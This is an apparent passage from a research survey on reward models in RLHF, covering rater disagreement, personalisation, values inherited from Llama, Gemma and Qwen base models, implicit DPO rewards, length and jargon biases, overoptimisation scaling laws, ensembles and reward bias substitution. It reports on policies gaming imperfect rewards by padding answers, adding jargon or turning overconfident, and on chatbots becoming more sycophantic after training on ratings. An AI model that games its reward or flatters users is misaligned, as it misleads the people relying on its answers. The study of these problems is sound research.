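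Adding more raters also can't help if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, the raters' choices can't reveal this difference. The researchers sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

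Their solution is to ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters to give more traditional answers, using DPO on the prompts from PRISM. When the training data contained PRISM's original answers, the trained model gave the more traditional reply in 56% of comparisons with the untrained model, barely better than chance. With the more varied answers, it did so in 81%. Another language model replaced the raters and also judged the results, so the experiment shows that the varied answers contain the necessary information, but not that real people would like the trained model.

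How developers handle conflicting ratings also matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares five ways of handling them when training a language model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229. Taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using only the cases on which everyone agreed lowered it by 0.039. That last approach probably also discarded a lot of data. Keeping every rating worked only slightly better than averaging them, so the main lesson is to avoid discarding the minority's ratings before training.

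### Rewards that include the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer, and training fits both to the comparisons with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of people will choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%. The model can therefore represent an answer that is good on average but divides people.

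The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In one half of the data, raters had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model did not receive the instruction the raters had followed, so the instruction was a hidden context. To detect its effect, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers, rather than from the spread of possible scores for each answer. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. A developer who saw such a low figure would know that something was missing from the data.

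The spread can also make a chatbot more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with a safe and a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. Another version of the researchers' method predicts a full distribution of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the very bottom of their distributions cut the figure to 13%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 68% to 66%.

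Avoiding answers that some raters strongly dislike makes sense when the dislike is about safety. On moral or political questions, the same caution could lead to bland answers that offend nobody. The method also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it shows that people are divided but not who is on which side. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding how a system should act on the disagreement. Community Alignment makes such a record possible for the prompts that ten or more people answered.

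### A different reward for each user

If the rater's identity is the hidden context, developers can add it to the model's input. The *PRISM-X* experiment tested this on the people whose preferences were used in training. Its 530 participants talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third also received ten learned vectors summarising the user's past ratings. The fourth received a written description of the user in its prompt.

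| Chatbot | Share of first answers chosen as best | Change in rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on pooled ratings, with a learned profile of the user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on a diverse group of people accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. The written descriptions made things worse, largely because those chatbots gave shorter answers. Personalisation may work better with more data, since half of the PRISM participants had supplied 19 or fewer comparisons. The age of the data was probably not the problem, because 92% of participants said the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

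Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, which are language models playing people. *PRISM-X* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play each participant, based on that person's profile. Even when GPT-4o could read the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, while people agreed with themselves 68.8% of the time. Its overall ranking of the four chatbots was nearly right but reversed the top two, so it gave the wrong answer on whether personalisation helped.

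New users are a further difficulty because the system has only a few of their choices to learn from. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a network that reads a person's past choices and predicts the next one without further training. They proved that it can keep making errors about some people even with unlimited examples. As a preference gets stronger, it has less effect on how often a person chooses the preferred answer. If the preference doubles from 2 to 4 points, the chance of choosing that answer rises only from 88% to 98%, and the network's simple way of averaging choices can't correct for this at every strength. They therefore added the time people take to decide, which is usually shorter when they have a clear preference, and this improved predictions on real decision data. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network,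 so a larger model might manage without the decision times.

Critics of personalisation can object that it avoids the collective choice and may reinforce people's biases. Kirk and colleagues raised related worries when they released PRISM. People may want things that are bad for them, such as a chatbot that acts like a human companion, or that conflict with other people's interests. The later experiment gives some support to the first worry. After training on people's ratings, the chatbots became more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and did more to form a relationship with the user, by 0.6 points. People gave higher ratings to chatbots that did these things.

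One reply is that a single chatbot for everyone has the same weakness. The figures for sycophancy cover both trained chatbots, including the one that had no information about individual users, so the likely cause is training on people's immediate reactions. A shared reward also imposes values, namely those that win the average comparison, and the low-income students in the college example lose out for no good reason. People have little need to agree on an answer that affects only the person who asked, such as a religious or secular reply to someone in mourning.

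Fitting a reward model to each user is a weaker solution when an answer affects other people. If a user wants help spreading a false rumour about a neighbour, a reward model fitted to that user would favour helping, and the neighbour's preferences would not count. Developers can set common limits and personalise within them, but people also disagree about where those limits should be.

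## Reward models that keep the values of the language model they are built on

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the last layer, which gives every possible next word a probability, with one that gives the whole answer a single score. Then they train the result on preference data, in which raters compare answers. The rest of the network starts with the weights from its earlier training, so two developers with identical comparisons can get reward models with different values if they start from different language models.

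### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had each of ten publicly available reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which a language model builds text. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000. Scoring every token, a method called exhaustive token search, is certain to find each model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

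One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, starting from Gemma for one and Llama for the other. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25, but reinforcement learning can magnify even a small gap.

Most of the ten models also gave higher scores to more common words, which suggests that the base model's tendencies had carried over into the reward. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the pattern weakened for questions about the best or greatest thing, but not for a question about the worst thing.

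This first study could not establish that the base model caused the differences. Three of the four Gemma-based models were at the top of a public leaderboard, above all the Llama-based ones. Once the researchers took leaderboard rank into account, the base model explained little of the remaining variation.

### Love, freedom and two lists of words

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with lists of words that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of motive. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the same ten reward models ranked the words.

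When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave certain words high scores would not show this reversal, because it would rank those words highly for both questions. A similar tendency may partly explain why, among words about moral principles, Llama-based models ranked those about authority higher than Gemma-based models did for both questions.

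The two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random one from the family with the higher average would exceed a random one from the other about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a great deal. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, 3.7 against 2.3 on average. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. The claim that Llama prefers freedom is therefore true only in comparison with Gemma.

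### Tracing the difference to the base model

The ten reward models came from several developers, who had used different data and methods. To find out whether the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models existed before preference training, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to the same words. They found the same difference in the instruction-tuned models and in the pretrained models that Meta and Google had built them from.

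They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty can be run backwards, so that the logarithm of new probability over old gives the reward, up to scaling and a constant. The raw logarithm exaggerates changes in tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

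where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A word that goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.35. A junk token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger logarithm, 6.9, but its score is practically zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure put those ten words at the top.

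In a comparison of the small versions of Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The strongest evidence comes from new reward models that the researchers trained. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings for both. The two models' rankings of agency and communion words differed most at the start of training. The gap narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but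 a gap remained.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then varied the data. A different collection of comparisons gave much the same result, but the difference between Llama and Gemma largely faded with about 100,000 comparisons or more.

That threshold may not hold for other models. In an exploratory test, the researchers added Qwen, a language model from Alibaba. The Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and this bias did not shrink during training. After more than 100,000 comparisons, the Qwen-based model still differed from the other two.

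Two reward models from another developer, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed widely after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method may explain the gap, because it was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and could have preserved its leanings too. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the method from that of the base model.

Preference data may correct these leanings so slowly because few of the comparisons bear on them. A reward model can perfectly fit a comparison between two recipes or two pieces of code and still rank love and freedom as it did before. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on contested topics such as immigration. The preferred and rejected answers in widely used preference datasets took nearly the same stances, so they provide little signal for changing a model's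 position. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in stance, preference training did change the model's position, which suggests that the content of the comparisons may matter more than their number.

Open-source developers tend to compare base models on performance, but Christian and colleagues argue that choosing one also means choosing values. Those values can affect the policy twice, through the reward model and through the policy's own base model. Suppose the policy's base model writes "freedom" twice as often as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.11 higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes "freedom" about six times as often as "love". If the reward model came from another family and scored "love" 0.11 higher instead, the optimal policy would favour "love" by about three to two.

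### Does the difference matter in long answers?

People seldom ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, so the practical importance of the finding depends on whether the difference persists in answers of ordinary length. There is little direct evidence on this. The controlled experiments also used small models and tracked only agency and communion, two of the many values that a base model might pass on.

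The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring answers by starting from filler text and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. One result for "the best thing ever" contained the words "authentic Love", surrounded by stray punctuation and "Cheers friend!" This resembles the one-word result, but the search began with a Gemma-based model and did not compare it with a Llama-based one. A KL penalty would also keep a policy away from such garbled text.

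*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reward models, when scoring full answers, rank those from their own base model's family slightly higher. This could be because the style is familiar, and have nothing to do with values.

Evidence from trained policies is mixed. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama models in every combination of two preference datasets and two methods, DPO and PPO. They gave the models awkward situations, such as a friend asking about a bad cake, and had them choose a reply from eight phrases. From these choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did in every combination. The choice of dataset shifted the weights,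 but the two models' overall profiles did not converge.

This supports the idea that the base model has a lasting influence, but it also makes the one-word results harder to interpret. Qwen generally gave less weight to kindness than Llama, even though the Qwen-based reward model had favoured words about relationships. The two experiments used different sizes of Qwen and measured different things, but a high score for "love" evidently does not predict that a model will give more weight to kindness.

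Studies of longer answers find that the data used after pretraining has more influence. Bhatia and colleagues had models answer 550 questions on contested topics in up to 256 tokens, and used GPT-4o to classify the stances. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely determined these stances. A Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points after training on real conversations with a chatbot, but by only 1 point when the same base model was trained on a set of artificial instructions.

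A reward that favours one set of values strongly enough can affect full answers. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate criteria, including how far an answer argues for liberal or conservative positions. They changed the weights on those two criteria, picked the highest-scoring answers and trained language models to imitate them. The models' answers moved in the intended political direction, even on topics left out of the training. But the researchers changed the weights on purpose, and a leaning that a reward model inherits from its language model may be much weaker.

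A direct test would be to train policies with matched Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models and compare their long responses. None of these studies did that. The pattern suggests looking first at questions where neither the fine-tuning examples nor the preference data favour one answer.

The criteria-based reward of Gaebler and colleagues is also a possible remedy, because developers can inspect and change the weight on each criterion. The full list has 329 criteria, drawn from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. When the researchers trained on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, ordinary reward models largely copied the bias, while the criteria-based reward passed on much less of it. It does not entirely remove the base model's influence, because in these experiments the model being trained also scored the answers on each criterion, and its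 leanings could affect the scores.

### Rewards read from a language model's own probabilities

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it also starts from the base model's probabilities, so the base model's values still affect the result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave copies of a Llama model different political leanings by training them on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. Further DPO on an even mixture of both sides' answers changed those leanings little. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed them, however strong they were. The questions were multiple-choice, so the result may not apply to essays.

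DPO also changes how a reward generalises. A model trained with it contains an implicit reward, which anyone can calculate from its probabilities:

implicit reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

An explicit reward model has a separate scoring layer, or head, that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

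Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. The implicit model was 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 points less accurate at worst.

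*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This refutes the proposed explanation that such models do worse because they have to learn both. The researchers trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but could not produce a single correct route. To recognise a correct answer, the model only has to raise that answer's probability relative to where it began, so the probability can remain tiny.

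Razin and colleagues instead trace the problem to the wording of answers. Suppose a model can reply "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never", and the training data contain only a preference for "Yes" over "No". The table shows a simplified example with β = 1, in which training changes only the last layer. For the explicit reward, the example assumes that the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes" and "Never" much like "No".

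| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 75.8% | +0.64 | +1.0 |
| Sure | 10% | 7.0% | −0.36 | +0.9 |
| No | 40% | 10.3% | −1.36 | −1.0 |
| Never | 10% | 7.0% | −0.36 | −0.9 |

Both rewards rank "Yes" above "No". But the implicit reward gives "Sure" and "Never" the same score, because training changed neither word's probability directly and both lost the same share of it to "Yes". The explicit reward correctly ranks "Sure" above "Never", because raising the score for "Yes" also raises it for answers with a similar representation. The researchers proved that this holds generally for one-word answers under these conditions. However long training lasts, the implicit reward does no better than chance on words that were not in the training data.

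With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of alternative words, which are often the ones a paraphrase uses. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four ways of expressing each. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

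The differences were smaller in realistic tests, and they did not all favour the explicit models. These are the average accuracies for six base models:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
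| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. Sensitivity to wording does not explain their 10-point lead on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for future work. This lead also means that the disadvantage Lin and colleagues found does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data.

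An explicit reward model handles paraphrases well because it uses the base model's internal representations, which group answers by meaning. Those representations may also carry Llama's and Gemma's different leanings into the reward, though Christian and colleagues have not yet traced the mechanism inside the network.

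## Reward models that favour long answers, and repairs that move the bias elsewhere

Length was one of the first spurious features researchers noticed in RLHF for language models. Long answers are often more complete than short ones, so a reward model can learn that longer is better, and a policy trained on it then pads its answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that policies in OpenAI's experiments sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that the preference data also tended to favour longer answers.

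### A slight imbalance in the data

Long answers also tend to contain more lists and more technical terms, so a simple correlation can't show which feature a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

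The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same public dataset. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. They differed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, and least often for lists. Both the models and people strongly favoured answers with lists, so a strong preference for a surface feature isn't always a mistake.

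To look for the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. If a reward model attributed this whole imbalance to jargon, the Bradley-Terry formula would give jargon an advantage of about 0.18 points. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would then multiply the odds of using jargon by about six.

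The reward models relied on such features more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary data often comes with expertise, which people value, but the rewriting added only the jargon. The study covered only single questions in English and used a small sample of 100 pairs per feature.

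### Newer reward models that penalise length

Developers have tried to remove reward models' preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a public leaderboard and one older. For school mathematics problems, they generated a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, about 180 words, then padded the correct one to about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding.

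The older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models did worse with the padding, so they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

Other biases also persisted in the newer models:

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the five reward models |
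|---|---|
| Began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Moved the correct answer within a list of options | Results varied by 2–28%, depending on the model |
| Had the user suggest a wrong answer | The models sided with the user 24–63% of the time |

The last row includes only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. Scores also rose or fell slightly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2–0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

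### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

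They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, true quality rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

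Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error instead of deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This gives d = a/2b and a maximum of a²/4b. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen for illustration. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out the number of samples at the peak:

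| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Here the first 16 samples bring about four fifths of the possible improvement, and sampling more than 1,400 answers makes the result worse.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A very small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The tornado answer had a proxy score of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but a much lower gold score. The proxy's top choice among 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure any that it shares with the proxies, or the errors people make when judging answers.

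Gao and colleagues discuss four ways a high proxy score can mislead, and they use two of these, random error and answers unlike the training data, to explain the curves. Choosing the answer with the highest score partly selects for luck, so quality improves less than the score does. If quality and error follow bell curves and vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Random error can slow the improvement but can't reverse it, so the researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but past some length they stop improving.

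Larger proxies had a lower b, so quality held up for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given divergence, though the researchers warn this may depend on the training settings.

Their formula also estimates how much fresh feedback helps. If developers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model k times, each round covers a distance of d/k. Adding up the rounds gives d × (a − b × log d + b × log k), a gain of b × d × log k over a single round. This assumes a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

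Later work found a similar pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

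Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much extra data can help. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of these is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and a policy can't reliably beat that limit using those comparisons alone. The limit is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

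The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, peak quality grew in line with the square root of log M, plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, while curves proportional to M or its square root fitted far worse. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train any policies.

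### Averaging several reward models

Another defence is to score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and use the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues instead average the weights of several reward models into a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

Averaging helps to the extent that the models make different errors. If every model's errors have a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of r, the average of k models has an error variance of

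r + (1 − r)/k

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the variance of the error from 1 to 0.2. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models share. Suppose five reward models overrate jargon by between 0.4 and 0.6 points, with an average of 0.5, and agree about everything else. With β = 0.1, a policy trained on their average multiplies the odds of jargon by 148, as it would with a single model that was wrong by 0.5. Using the lowest of the five scores reduces the multiplier only to 55. Some ensembles also lower an answer's score when their members disagree about it, but this gives no protection when all the members make the same mistake.

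Averaging the models' weights has the same weakness. If the models share an internal representation and differ only in the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum, averaging their weights gives exactly the same result as averaging their scores.

Ensembles worked in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world because the five reward models seldom made the same large error. The four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had all learned from the same dataset, so an ensemble of them would probably still favour jargon. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

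### Correcting one feature at a time

If developers know which feature a reward model scores too highly, they can try to correct the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models to score the feature lower.

After the repair, disagreement between the reward models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original reward models had scored lists about as highly as people did, and sycophancy somewhat lower, so training against these features increased the disagreement.

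Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. They change its internal representation of each answer, which is a long list of numbers, h. To find the direction that corresponds to length, the researchers average h over padded answers, subtract the average over concise answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to length 1. They call the result p and remove it from the representation of every new answer:

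corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

If h were just two numbers, (3, 2), and p pointed along the first, the corrected representation would be (0, 2). In a real model, p usually involves many of the numbers.

In the older reward model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general benchmark, although the researchers had found the direction using only mathematics problems. Average accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed, at 69.3% compared with 70.1%. When the five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

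The same method reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. After the correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they got right and hesitant answers higher on questions they got wrong. In one model, the correction roughly doubled the correlation between the confidence the model favoured and the correctness of its choice, from 0.18 to 0.39. But removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another model, the full correction cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a correction of half the strength left it unchanged.

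The method failed on sycophancy. Any correction that made the reward models agree less with a user's wrong suggestion also caused other problems, such as making them agree less with correct suggestions. The models' representations of agreeing with the user and of being right apparently overlap too much for a single direction to separate them.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

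A correction can work as intended on its target and still cause problems elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used one of the five reward models from the earlier study to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated each version four times.

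| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the problem.

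Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from the reward leads the policy to exploit another. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already favour confident answers. The experiment shows that the penalty raised confidence and lowered accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the first change caused the second. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts.

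A simplified example with two features shows how the shift can happen. Suppose that the length and confidence of the base model's answers follow bell curves, and we measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The reward model gives 0.3 points for each unit of length and 0.2 for each unit of confidence. Long answers contain more hedging, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty,

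shift in a feature = (its own reward + correlation × the other feature's reward) / β

With β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.3 per unit of length exactly cancels the reward for length:

| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.4 | (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.1 |
| With the length penalty | (0 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = −0.2 | (0.2 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 0.4 |

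The reward for confidence is 0.2 in both rows. The original reward also favoured long answers, which kept confidence down because long answers contain more hedging. The length penalty cancels that preference, so confidence rises by 0.3. Doubling the penalty would raise it by another 0.3.

### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policy that training would produce with it and without it. They ask whether true quality rises or falls, and whether the policy shifts towards or away from any other spurious feature:

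| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty in their experiment was a harmful substitution, with accuracy on open questions as the measure of quality.

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers prepared in advance. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

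We can see why by adding accuracy to the example. Suppose that accuracy is all people really want, that the reward model gives it 1 point per unit, and that it has no correlation with confidence. Cancelling the reward for length changes any other feature by −0.3/0.5, or −0.6, times that feature's correlation with length. Four base models could then give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
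|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.12 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.30 | +0.12 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.30 | −0.12 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.12 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the penalty and the audit set are the same in all four cases, so every test on the audit set gives the same result. The outcomes differ because they depend on which features occur together in the base model's own answers. This argument holds only if the audit answers come from a source other than the base model, as they usually do in public benchmarks.

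A test that only checks rankings can also miss a change in the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. If a flattering answer scores 0.5 too high and β is 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of flattery by 148, and doubling the scores raises that multiplier to about 22,000. Subtracting a feature from the reward usually changes the spread of the scores, so a repair can accidentally make the optimisation stronger or weaker.

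Lamparth and colleagues also proved that developers can identify the outcome by examining answers from the policies trained with and without the repair. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which are based on the average quality and features of those answers. Measuring these is difficult because developers need some way to judge true quality, and they can detect a shift only in the features they thought to measure.

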